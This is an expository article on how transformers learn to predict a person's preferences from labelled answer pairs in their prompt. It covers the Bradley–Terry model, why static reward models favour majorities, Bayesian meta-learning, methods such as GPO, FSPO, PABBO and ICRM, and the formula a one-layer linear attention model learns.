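# How transformers learn to predict preferences from examples given in their prompt

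## What does it mean to predict a preference from examples in a prompt?

In-context preference prediction is a machine learning task in which a model receives a few choices one person made, each between two options, and predicts which of two new options that person would choose. The model is usually a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It learns about the person only from its input, the prompt, while its weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same. The task matters mainly for language models because their developers train them on human judgements of which of two answers is better, and people judge differently.

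Suppose someone asks an assistant four questions and gets two answers to each. On the first question, they pick a 100-word answer over a 400-word one, and on the second, a 200-word answer over a 500-word one. On the third, they pick a 300-word answer with two worked examples over a 200-word answer with none. On the fourth, they pick a 100-word answer over a 600-word one. A fifth question has a 200-word answer without a worked example and a 600-word answer with one. They seem more likely to pick the shorter answer, but they might not, since they also seem to like worked examples.

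A preference pair consists of two options and a label showing which one the person chose. The four labelled pairs in the prompt are the context pairs, and the fifth, whose label is missing, is the query pair.

### Rewards and the Bradley–Terry model

To turn the bet into a probability, most work in this area assumes that each option has a reward for the person, a single number for how much they value it. The Bradley–Terry model then links rewards to choices:

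P(second chosen) = σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the first and second options, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95, so even then the option with the lower reward is chosen about one time in twenty. Ernst Zermelo devised the formula in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023).

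To judge options it has never seen, a model needs a way to compute an option's reward, and the simplest is a weighted sum. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes each answer by a list of features φ and gives each type of person a reward vector θ, which holds the weight that type of person puts on each feature. The reward is φᵀθ, the sum of each feature times its weight. Only the difference between two rewards affects the predicted choice, so a pair can be represented by its difference feature d, the features of the second option minus those of the first. The formula then becomes P(second chosen) = σ(dᵀθ). The label z is +1 if the person chose the second option and −1 if they chose the first.

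With length in hundreds of words and the number of worked examples as the two features, the case above looks like this (the number of examples in the first two pairs is filled in for the sake of the arithmetic):

| Pair | First answer | Second answer | d | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (4, 1) | (3, 1) | −1 |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (2, 1) | (−3, 0) | +1 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | +1 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (6, 0) | (5, 0) | −1 |
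| Query | (2, 0) | (6, 1) | (4, 1) | ? |

For a person with θ = (−0.5, 1), every extra hundred words lowers the reward by half a unit and every worked example raises it by one. On the query pair the gap is 4 × (−0.5) + 1 = −1, so they choose the long answer with probability 0.27. The chance that they make exactly the four recorded choices is 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.92, or about 0.38. Someone who minds length less, with θ = (−0.2, 1), would make the same four choices with probability 0.16, and would choose the long answer on the query pair with probability 0.55. The four choices therefore favour the first description by a little over two to one, which is too weak to rule out the second. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes N binary choices as an N-bit description of a user, which can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of person, or sixteen for four choices.

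### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

The first assumption is that one number per option, its reward, is enough to predict choices. Only differences between rewards affect the prediction, so data can determine the rewards only up to an added constant. In the linear version, a feature that is equal in both options cancels out of d. A person's choices between two equally polite answers therefore carry no information about how much they value politeness.

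A single scale also forces preferences to be transitive. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C, and by a definite amount, because the odds multiply. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the odds of preferring A to B are 2.7 to 1. If B's is 2 higher than C's, the odds of preferring B to C are 7.4 to 1. A's reward is then 3 higher than C's, so the odds of preferring A to C are 20 to 1. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give rock–paper–scissors as the standard example of where this fails. Each option beats one rival and loses to the other, and no set of scores can reproduce that. They also compare the number of pairs with the number of free parameters. Ten options form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the Bradley–Terry model has only nine free numbers to fit them. Some researchers drop the single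 scale for this reason. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one alternative, the General Preference Model, which scores pairs of answers directly and so can represent cycles.

The usual statistical treatment also assumes that, given the rewards, each choice is independent of the others. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, make this assumption even for repeated choices by one user on one task. The assumption is convenient but probably often false. Sun and colleagues point out that a person's criteria may shift as they gain experience or change their goals, in which case their early and late choices do not come from the same θ. Fang and colleagues note that which pairs are compared must also not depend on the rewards. An assistant that stops offering long answers to someone who dislikes them would violate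 this requirement.

A set of pairwise probabilities, none of them 0 or 1, can be produced by rewards under the model if and only if, for every three options, the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is as probable as the reverse cycle. Hamilton and colleagues trace the derivation of this test to I. J. Good in 1955. A rock–paper–scissors pattern in which each option beats the next 80% of the time fails by a wide margin, since one cycle has probability 0.512 and the other 0.008.

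Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data developers have, which are pairs of winning and losing answers to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model fits the data exactly if and only if, for any two answers y and y′, the frequency with which y beats y′ divided by the frequency with which y′ beats y equals h(y)/h(y′) for some positive function h. The reward is then the logarithm of h. One way to guarantee this condition is to draw winners and losers independently of each other, as happens when engineers produce the good answers with one system and the bad answers with another. Human comparisons are not guaranteed to meet it. When the condition fails, fitting still finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. The fit can therefore be poor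 on comparisons that are rare in the data.

Pooling several people's choices can produce a cycle even when each person is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Researchers who fit a single ordering usually treat such cycles as noise, a practice that *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes in work on language models' own choices. Sun and colleagues assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own θ, which is therefore a weaker assumption than that a whole population follows it with a single θ.

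### What a static reward model does with disagreement

The stronger claim is standard in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to fit a language model to people's judgements, developers first train a reward model on comparisons from many people. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a language model turns a prompt and an answer into a vector of features and a final layer takes a weighted sum of them. This is the linear reward again, except that the features are learned in training and everyone shares the same weights. Training adjusts the model so that σ(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer) is high across the data.

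Such a model gives an answer the same score whoever is asking, and Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, stress that it cannot adapt to new preferences without further training. Suppose half the users want concise answers, the other half want detailed ones, and both feel equally strongly. Each kind of answer then wins half the comparisons, so the best-fitting difference in reward is zero. The model learns that length does not matter, even though it matters to every user.

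When preferences split unevenly, the majority tends to win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted rewards rank options by Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an option would win, averaged over all its rivals. Borda count depends on how many people prefer an option and very little on how much it matters to them. In the paper's example, the users of a college-admissions assistant are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Poorer students then lose information they depend on, while the benefit to the majority is slight.

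The reversal also occurs under the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose the second answer's reward is 1 higher than the first's for four people in five, and 5 lower for the fifth. The second answer wins about 59% of the comparisons, so a static model scores it higher, even though its average reward is 0.2 lower. Aiyer and Shao explain that the model's score gap and the average reward gap can differ in sign because the sigmoid flattens out, so beyond a certain point a stronger dislike hardly changes the probability of choosing an answer.

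One remedy is to train a separate reward model for each known group, but Sun and colleagues object that developers must define the groups in advance and retrain whenever someone new fits none of them. There is too little data to train a separate model for each person. Aiyer and Shao report that one public dataset from Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers, held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

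### Learning from the prompt instead

In-context learning lets a model adapt to a person's preferences without retraining. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, define it as a model's ability to take a prompt of input–output examples plus a new input and produce the matching output, without updating its parameters. GPT-3 can translate a French word into English after seeing a few translated words in its prompt. For preferences, the inputs are pairs of options and the outputs are the person's labels. A static reward model computes a score from the question and the answer, while an in-context one also uses the context pairs. The same model can therefore make opposite predictions about the same query pair for two people who supply different examples. Training still shapes how the model uses examples, but it no longer has to cover each future user's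 tastes.

This line of work began when Garg and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic linear functions with 20 inputs, drawing a new function for every prompt. On new functions, the trained model did about as well as least squares, the optimal method for that problem. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) applied the idea to opinions. They trained a transformer on the survey answers of some groups, and it predicted those of other groups from a few examples. Their tests covered 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries, and they also tried the method on individual users. Singh and colleagues then treated each user as a separate learning task, including users who want concise answers and users who want long ones, whose choices are exact opposites. Preferences are harder to predict than the functions in Garg and colleagues' experiments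 because a preference label gives one noisy bit about dᵀθ, whereas each of their examples gave the function's exact value.

### How attention uses the examples

Attention lets each piece of a transformer's input draw on the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) made it the basis of the whole architecture. Each piece of input enters the attention layer as a vector, a list of numbers, which the layer multiplies by three trained matrices to get three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. To compute the output for one position, the layer takes the inner product of that position's query with each key, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. These scores measure how relevant each position is to the one being computed. The layer converts the scores into weights and outputs the weighted sum of the values, which hold the information each position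 passes on.

Standard attention converts scores to weights with the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. Vaswani and colleagues first divide the scores by the square root of the key's dimension to keep them from growing too large. Linear attention omits the softmax and uses the inner products themselves as weights. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) describes versions that first pass keys and queries through a fixed function and save computation on long inputs. Suppose three context pairs have scores of 2, 0 and −1 and their values are the labels +1, −1 and +1. Softmax gives weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 and an output of 0.77. Linear attention, averaging over the three, gives (2 − 0 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The third label now counts in reverse, because its weight is negative. This can make sense for preference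 pairs, because a person who chose the second answer when it was shorter has given evidence against a second answer that is longer.

Theorists usually also replace the key and query matrices, W_K and W_Q, with a single matrix U = W_KᵀW_Q. This leaves the scores unchanged, because the score between a context input x and a query input x′ is (W_K x)ᵀ(W_Q x′) = xᵀUx′. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also takes this step. Sun and colleagues use a single linear attention layer of this kind. Each pair enters as its difference feature and its label. The scores depend only on the difference features, and only the labels are used as values, so the prediction is a weighted vote of the person's past choices. Training can change only the attention matrix U.

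Theorists often study linear attention because its algebra is tractable, but real language models use softmax. Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, acknowledge that softmax performs markedly better in practice, partly because it handles changes in prompt length better. They also show that when the inputs are independent draws from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero, the output of a softmax layer approaches that of a linear one as the prompt grows, and the two remain similar throughout training. A prompt with four or even twenty of someone's choices is far from that limit, and the features of real answers need not be Gaussian.

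## What are these models trained to do?

Developers train these models on the task they will face in use: given some of a person's choices, predict others. In training the person has already made those other choices, so the developers can check each prediction. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw a person from the training population.
2. Split the person's recorded choices at random into context pairs, which keep their labels, and target pairs, whose labels the model does not see.
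3. Run the model on the context pairs and each target pair to get a probability for each option in the target pair.
4. Compute a loss, a number that falls as the model gives more probability to what the person really chose, and change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.
5. Draw another person and start again.

To predict a new person's preferences after training, the developers run only step 3, with the query pair in place of a target pair. People in the training population disagree, so no single set of tastes gives a low loss on all of them. Beyond a certain point, the model can improve only by using the context pairs. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning because the weights come to encode a method for learning a new person's tastes.

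The papers differ in what they treat as a person. Sun and colleagues use a reward vector θ and generate labels from it with the Bradley–Terry model. In Group Preference Optimization (GPO), Zhao and colleagues draw a demographic group or a country. They also draw the number of context examples at random, from one up to all but one, so that the same weights are trained on both short and long contexts. Few-Shot Preference Optimization (FSPO), the method of Singh and colleagues, needs only an identifier showing which choices came from the same user. Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, draw one of a fixed number of preference groups to train what they call a Preference Pretrained Transformer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PABBO*, mostly use artificial people, each a random function that gives every option a value. In Variational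 In-Context Reward Modeling (ICRM), Hong and colleagues fill each context with up to 16 pairs from their training data and do not separate people, because they assume that each dataset reflects one consistent criterion.

### Why the ideal model makes a Bayesian prediction

Most of these methods use log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. The loss is 0.22 if that probability was 0.8, 1.61 if it was 0.2, and 4.61 if it was 0.01.

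Suppose the training population contains two equally common types of people. On any question, the first type picks the long answer with probability 0.8 and the second type with probability 0.2. The model's context contains four choices by one person: long, long, long, short. Out of 10,000 people, 5,000 belong to the first type, and about 5,000 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 512 of them would make these choices. About 5,000 × 0.2³ × 0.8 = 32 people of the second type would do the same. So 512 of the 544 people with this context, or 16/17, are of the first type. On the next question, about 0.8 × 512 + 0.2 × 32 = 416 of the 544 would pick the long answer, or 76.5%.

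The model receives the same input for all 544 people, so it must give them all the same probability of choosing the long answer. Its average loss is 0.5456 if it outputs 0.765, 0.5493 if it treats everyone as the first type and outputs 0.8, 0.693 if it outputs 0.5, and 1.09 if it outputs 0.99. The best output is 0.765, the share of people who choose the long answer. Bayes' rule gives the same number, because the first type has probability 16/17 and the next choice is therefore "long" with probability 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 = 0.765. The model reaches this number without any information about types, because the loss depends only on the choices.

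The argument holds for any population. Fix a context C and a query pair, let p be the probability that a random person with that context chooses the second option, and let q be the model's output. The expected loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of the expected loss in q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. Here p is the Bayesian posterior prediction, the average of σ(dᵀθ) over all reward vectors, each weighted by its probability given C. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) proved the general version of this result and trained transformers on it. They showed that the expected loss is the sum of the uncertainty that remains in the Bayesian prediction, which no model can reduce, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the Bayesian prediction and the model's. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability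 distributions are, and is zero only when they are the same. A model too simple to express the Bayesian prediction can at best reach the closest prediction it can express, as measured by KL divergence.

The training population acts as the prior, meaning the model's belief about a person before it sees any of their choices. If only one person in ten belonged to the first type, the same four choices would give that type a probability of 0.64, and the prediction would drop from 0.765 to 0.584. However many long answers someone picks, the ideal prediction stays below 0.8, because nobody in the training population picks them more than 80% of the time. *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second* (2026), which applies the method in ecology, correctly limits its guarantee of an exact posterior to datasets the prior can produce. A context that no one in the training population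 could produce never enters the loss, so training does not determine what the model predicts there.

Trained transformers can come close to this ideal. Müller and colleagues tested theirs on Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions and have exact posteriors that are easy to compute. The model's averages and confidence intervals were almost identical to the exact ones, and the match improved as they trained on more datasets. *Universal priors* (2026) describes a harder check, which used a prior made of a few possibilities. The exact Bayesian estimator did not do well everywhere on this prior, and the trained transformer made nearly the same estimates, so the two did not agree merely because both were close to the truth. Neither test used comparisons between options.

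*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) works out how much training data this takes, using squared error instead of log loss. The error also has two parts: the model's distance from the Bayesian prediction, and the remaining uncertainty about the task. Wakayama and Suzuki bound the first part for a simplified transformer that gives all examples equal weight. One term in the bound shrinks with the total number of training examples, while another shrinks only with the number of training prompts. Each prompt comes from a new task, so this suggests that more choices from the same people cannot fully replace more people. The second part depends only on the context. When the tasks fall into a few types, uncertainty about the type shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. In the example above, each choice multiplies or divides the odds between the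 two types by four.

### Predicting the winner with rewards that depend on the context

The objectives differ in what the model outputs and in how they turn that output into a loss:

| Method | Output | Loss on a target |
|---|---|---|
| In-context Bradley–Terry | A reward for each answer, or one score for the pair | Log loss |
| GPO | A preference score for each response | Log loss |
| FSPO | Probabilities of answers, which also serve as rewards | Squared distance from a fixed margin |
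| Preference Pretrained Transformer | Probabilities of answers, which also serve as rewards | Log loss |
| PABBO | An estimated value for each option, and the next pair to ask about | Log loss plus a reinforcement learning loss |
| ICRM | A utility and a confidence score for each answer | Expected log loss plus a KL penalty |

In-context Bradley–Terry training changes the usual reward-model loss least. Wang and colleagues only make the reward r depend on the context C:

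loss = −log σ(r(chosen | C) − r(rejected | C)).

Sun and colleagues instead compute a single score s for the pair and use the loss −½[(1 + z) log σ(s) + (1 − z) log σ(−s)]. Since z is either +1 or −1, one term is always zero and the loss simplifies to −log σ(zs). This is the same loss as before when s is the difference between two rewards.

A reward trained this way depends on both how strong a person's preference is and how much evidence the context gives about it. After the four choices in the example, the ideal difference in reward between a long and a short answer is log(0.765/0.235), or 1.18. With no context pairs, the ideal difference is zero, even though every person in the population has a clear preference. So a small difference can mean either that the person hardly cares or that the context doesn't yet show which kind of answer they prefer.

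Scoring each answer separately also has a drawback, because the resulting rewards may be unable to match the Bayesian prediction on all pairs at once. The Bayesian prediction averages over the people who might have made the choices in the context, and that average need not follow the Bradley–Terry model even if each person's choices do.

Wang and colleagues also train a version that stores the context in temporary weights, so the examples no longer need to be in the prompt when the model scores a new answer. For each context pair, this version adds ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ to a weight matrix. Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal vectors for the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction derived from the part of the model that computes rewards, and η is a step size. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of its update. The loss on the target pairs is still the Bradley–Terry log loss, and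 the permanent weights do not change when the model adapts to a new person.

### A score for each response

GPO does not compare answers in pairs. Zhao and colleagues use survey questions and treat each answer option as a response, whose label y is the share of the group that chose it. If 60% of a group picked "agree", that option has y = 0.6. For a group with n labelled responses, of which the first m form the context, training maximises the average of

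Σ log p(yᵢ | x₁…xₙ, y₁…yₘ), with i running from m + 1 to n.

Each x is an embedding, a vector that a language model computes from the question and the response together. The responses to a question are kept together, either in the context or in the targets, and a softmax makes their predicted shares sum to one. The language model's weights stay fixed, and only a separate, smaller transformer is trained. This transformer receives each response as a single vector, so a long response takes up no more of its input than a short one.

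If a group's answers are independent draws from fixed tastes, their order carries no information, so the Bayesian prediction does not depend on it. Zhao and colleagues build this into the architecture by removing the positional encodings, which mark where each piece of input stands in a standard transformer. Reordering the context therefore cannot change a prediction. Without positions, nothing would link each score to its response, so they join the two into one input vector. Targets get a zero where the score would be.

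The developers also restrict attention so that context examples can attend to one another, but a target can attend only to the context, not to other targets. The prediction for one response therefore does not depend on which others the developers ask about with it. This fits the formula's assumption that the targets are independent once the context is known. Zhao and colleagues also tried versions that model dependence between targets and saw no noticeable improvement. Ignoring the order of the examples is a poor fit for people whose tastes drift, since their recent choices should count for more.

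### The policy as its own reward model

GPO, like a reward model, scores answers but does not write them. FSPO and the Preference Pretrained Transformer train the policy, which is the model that writes the answers. Both use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, show how the two forms are related when there is a context. Suppose the aim is a policy π that earns high reward but stays close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before preference training. A number β sets how much departures from the reference cost. The best policy is then

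π(y | x, C) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y | C)/β) / Z,

where x is the question, y the answer, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. Both answers to a question have the same Z, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference in reward is then βh, where

h = log[π(chosen | x, C)/π_ref(chosen | x)] − log[π(rejected | x, C)/π_ref(rejected | x)].

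So h measures how much more the context raises the probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. Putting βh into the Bradley–Terry loss gives −log σ(βh). Lau and colleagues train the Preference Pretrained Transformer with this loss, giving each preference group equal weight in the average. They call the loss history-dependent because C is the history of the user's earlier choices.

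Dong and colleagues use the same idea to train agents that move around a room or control a robot hand. Their reference policy picks actions uniformly at random, so its terms cancel. They also multiply the log-probability of the rejected action by a factor below one. They argue that without this factor, the policy could satisfy the comparisons by spreading probability over many poor actions instead of raising the probability of the preferred one.

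Singh and colleagues mainly use a squared loss from a related method called IPO, though their framework also allows DPO:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))².

The squared loss pushes h towards a fixed margin of 1/(2β). The label isn't available to the model in advance, so the best h depends on how likely each label is. If p is the Bayesian probability that the person prefers the first of two answers, the squared loss is lowest when h, measured in favour of that answer, equals (2p − 1)/(2β). With p = 0.765, that is 53% of the full margin. Under the log loss, the best h is log(p/(1 − p))/β, which grows without limit as p approaches one. Both losses therefore lead an ideal policy to encode the Bayesian prediction, but the squared loss keeps h within the fixed margin even when the context leaves little doubt.

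FSPO has an optional step in which the model writes a description of the user, then answers with both the description and the past choices in its prompt. Singh and colleagues also train this step on pairs of descriptions, where the preferred description is the one closer in meaning to the user's true description. The users in the training data must therefore have known descriptions, as synthetic users do.

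Lau and colleagues derive their loss by simplifying a more ambitious goal. In use, their model writes two answers to each question, the user picks one, and the result is added to the history. Training for this whole process would reward the model for offering informative pairs early, because they would help it serve the user better later. But this goal is hard to optimise because the history depends on the policy being trained. Lau and colleagues simplify it by taking the training histories from the reference policy and assigning each training user to exactly one of the groups. Using the reference policy's histories removes any reward for offering informative pairs, and means that the model learns from histories unlike those it will later create. They tested the method only on a small artificial problem with three groups and four possible answers.

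### Choosing the next comparison

PABBO trains a transformer to find a person's favourite option, such as a visual design, in as few comparisons as possible. The transformer has two outputs. One predicts choices, and the other picks the next pair to show, which Lau and colleagues did not train their model to do. The training loss is the sum of the losses for the two outputs, weighted equally.

For prediction, the model gives each option a Gaussian distribution over its possible value. It draws a value for each of two options, passes the difference through the sigmoid, and compares the result with the recorded choice using log loss. For the choice of pairs, the model scores many candidate pairs and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The loss over T comparisons is

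−Σ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ log π(pairₜ | history, t, T), with t running from 1 to T.

Here rₜ is the value of the best option shown so far, and γ sets the weight given to later steps. The model thus learns to favour pairs that led to high values. Its input also includes the number of comparisons left, so it can explore early and settle on good options later.

At first this signal is weak, because a policy that knows nothing about the person's tastes rarely finds good options. Zhang and colleagues therefore train on prediction alone for a while before adding the second loss. They also keep the options for the two tasks separate, so no information about values leaks from one to the other. Training needs the true value of each option, which artificial people provide. When only rankings are available, scores based on them can replace the true values.

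The reward depends only on the best option found, so the policy isn't rewarded for learning how a person ranks options they dislike. Other uses of the model might need that ranking.

### Adding a measure of confidence

ICRM addresses the ambiguity in ordinary rewards, where a small difference can mean weak feelings or weak evidence. For each answer the model outputs a utility u and a confidence score s. From these, Hong and colleagues build a Beta distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities, to describe the chance v that the person prefers the winning answer to the losing one. Its mean μ and concentration τ are

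μ = σ(u_w − u_l) and τ = softplus(s_w) + softplus(s_l) + 1,

where w and l mark the winning and losing answers, and softplus(s) = log(1 + eˢ) keeps the terms positive. The mean is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. A larger τ packs the distribution more tightly around it. The loss is

−E[log v] + (λ/N) × KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1)).

The first term is the log loss averaged over the Beta distribution. The second penalizes that distribution for moving away from Beta(1, 1), which is uniform over v. N is the number of context pairs, so the penalty weakens as the context grows, and λ sets its overall strength.

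Hong and colleagues proved that for a single recorded choice the loss has one minimum, at Beta(1 + N/λ, 1), where N is the number of context pairs. Bayes' rule would give the same distribution after N/λ identical choices, starting from a uniform prior. With four context pairs and their preferred λ of 0.1, one recorded choice counts as forty, and the distribution's mean is 41/42, or 0.976. The standard Bradley–Terry loss would keep pushing the probability towards one.

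A model cannot tell apart people who gave the same context, though, so its best output must balance their different choices. If a share p of them prefer the first answer, the same algebra gives an ideal mean of (1 + pN/λ)/(2 + N/λ). In the example with p = 0.765, this is 0.752, so the penalty pulls the Bayesian prediction slightly towards one half. The ideal τ is 2 + N/λ, whatever the context pairs contain. Four irrelevant examples should therefore produce as much confidence as four revealing ones, and in an ideally trained model τ would depend only on the number of examples. This weakens the case for interpreting τ as a measure of evidence about the person.

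To find out which part of the loss matters, Hong and colleagues trained four versions of a four-billion-parameter language model on the same data. They then tested them on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human comparisons that concern the safety of answers. In each test they flipped a share r of the labels in the context, from none to all in steps of a tenth, and recorded the share of new pairs on which the model followed the flipped preference. Their calibration error is the average gap between the two shares:

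| Training loss | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context Bradley–Terry | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| ICRM without the KL penalty | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ICRM with a fixed KL penalty | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ICRM with a penalty that weakens with N | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The KL penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The Beta distribution alone makes little difference, as expected from the formula. Without the penalty, the loss is lowest when τ is unlimited, which makes it the ordinary log loss. Weakening the penalty as the context grows helps at 32 examples, more than any training context contained, but a fixed penalty does better at four. The figures have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

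A low calibration error here means that the model responds in proportion to the mixture of labels in its examples, whereas the usual calibration error measures whether events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. A model that followed the flipped preference on half the pairs, whatever the context contained, would score 0.27, about the same as in-context Bradley–Terry. One that always followed the majority of its examples would score 0.18, although doing so is sensible if the flipped labels are one person's mistakes. Responding in proportion suits a developer who wants to blend two standards, but it does not always give the best prediction for an individual.

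Why the penalty helps is less clear. At the ideal optimum, it moves every probability towards one half but never across it, so the model would pick the same answer in every pair, and have the same calibration error, as it would without the penalty. The benefit must therefore arise during training. Hong and colleagues show that the penalty resists the growth of extreme probabilities on the training data, which may leave the model more responsive to its context.

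The way the contexts were drawn could also explain the poor result for in-context Bradley–Terry. If all the training labels follow one criterion, a model can store that criterion in its weights and reach the lowest possible log loss without using the labels in the context. In the two-type example, those labels helped only because people in the training population disagreed with each other.

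## What prediction rule does a one-layer transformer learn?

A transformer with a single linear attention layer learns to predict the outcome of the query pair with one short formula:

P(second chosen) = σ((1/N) Σ zₗ dₗᵀ U d_q), with l running from 1 to N.

N is the number of context pairs, dₗ and zₗ are the difference feature and label of pair l, and d_q is the difference feature of the query pair. Sun and colleagues simplify a standard attention layer by fixing in advance everything except the attention matrix U.

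### From the prompt to the formula

Suppose a person cares about two features of an answer, the number of worked examples and the length in hundreds of words. They see four pairs of answers. They pick the second answer when it has one more worked example, and reject it when it is 100 words longer. They also pick it in the last two pairs, where it has one more example and is 100 words longer in one pair and 100 words shorter in the other. In the query pair, the second answer has one more worked example and is 200 words longer, so the model has to predict whether the extra example outweighs the extra length for this person.

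The prompt matrix has one column for each pair:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, examples | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First answer, length | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Second answer, examples | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second answer, length | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Label z | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The 0 in the last cell is a placeholder for the unknown label. *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same placeholder in the architecture that Sun and colleagues build on.

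Before the attention layer, a fixed step subtracts the first answer's features from the second's and leaves the label alone. The five columns become (1, 0, +1), (0, 1, −1), (1, 1, +1), (1, −1, +1) and (1, 2, 0). Each column e now consists of a difference feature d and a label z. For the query column, the attention layer computes

e_q + (1/N) Σ W_V eₗ (eₗᵀ W_KQ e_q),

where W_V is the value matrix and W_KQ is the key and query matrices merged into one. Sun and colleagues give W_V a 1 in the bottom-right corner and zeros everywhere else. W_KQ has U in its top-left block, which covers the features, and zeros everywhere else. The formula follows in four steps:

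1. The attention score eₗᵀ W_KQ e_q reduces to dₗᵀ U d_q, because the zeros remove the labels from it.
2. The value W_V eₗ reduces to the label zₗ, because the zeros remove the features.
3. The last entry of the query column therefore changes from 0 to (1/N) Σ zₗ dₗᵀ U d_q. The query column adds nothing to this sum because its own label is 0.
4. The sigmoid turns the result into a probability, and the model predicts the second option if it exceeds one half.

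### What the simplifications leave out

The model is given the features of each answer, and each pair shares a column with its label, whereas in a language model's prompt the answers and the label occupy separate positions. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, studied linear attention on regression prompts that also put inputs and labels in separate positions. They found solutions in which the first layer joins each input to its label and only the later layers make the prediction. So a model that reads ordinary text would probably need at least two layers to apply the rule that the model here applies with one.

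The subtraction step is less restrictive, since an attention layer could learn to subtract. Without the fixed step, the trained block would need four times as many entries, and the layer would have to learn that only differences matter.

The zeros in W_V and W_KQ have a larger effect. With two features, these are three-by-three matrices with 18 entries between them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, show that the prediction depends only on the last row of W_V and all but the last column of W_KQ, which together have nine entries. Four of the nine make up U. A fifth is the 1 in W_V, and fixing it doesn't restrict the possible predictions because U can absorb any change of scale. Sun and colleagues set the remaining four to zero.

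Two of those four entries, written here as w, sit below U in W_KQ. If w were not zero, it would add zₗwᵀd_q to the score of each context pair. The layer then multiplies the score by the label, and since zₗ² = 1, every pair would contribute the same amount, wᵀd_q. This is a static reward model with weights w. Without it, the layer must predict 0.5 whenever the context pairs cancel out, even if nine in ten people in the training population prefer short answers. The other two entries, in W_V, would let the features of a context pair affect the prediction regardless of its label.

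Some evidence suggests that the zeros are harmless. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that the best possible layer for linear regression has these zeros. Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026), in *In-context classification*, studied noisy binary labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. They kept a trainable vector similar to w and showed that its best value is zero when the number of training prompts is unlimited. They also trained complete key, query and value matrices on 16 features. The outputs closely matched their theory of the simplified layer, with small deviations at the extremes when contexts were short and there were few training prompts. But in both papers the reward vectors point in every direction equally often, so the population has no average preference for w to store,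 whereas real populations usually have one.

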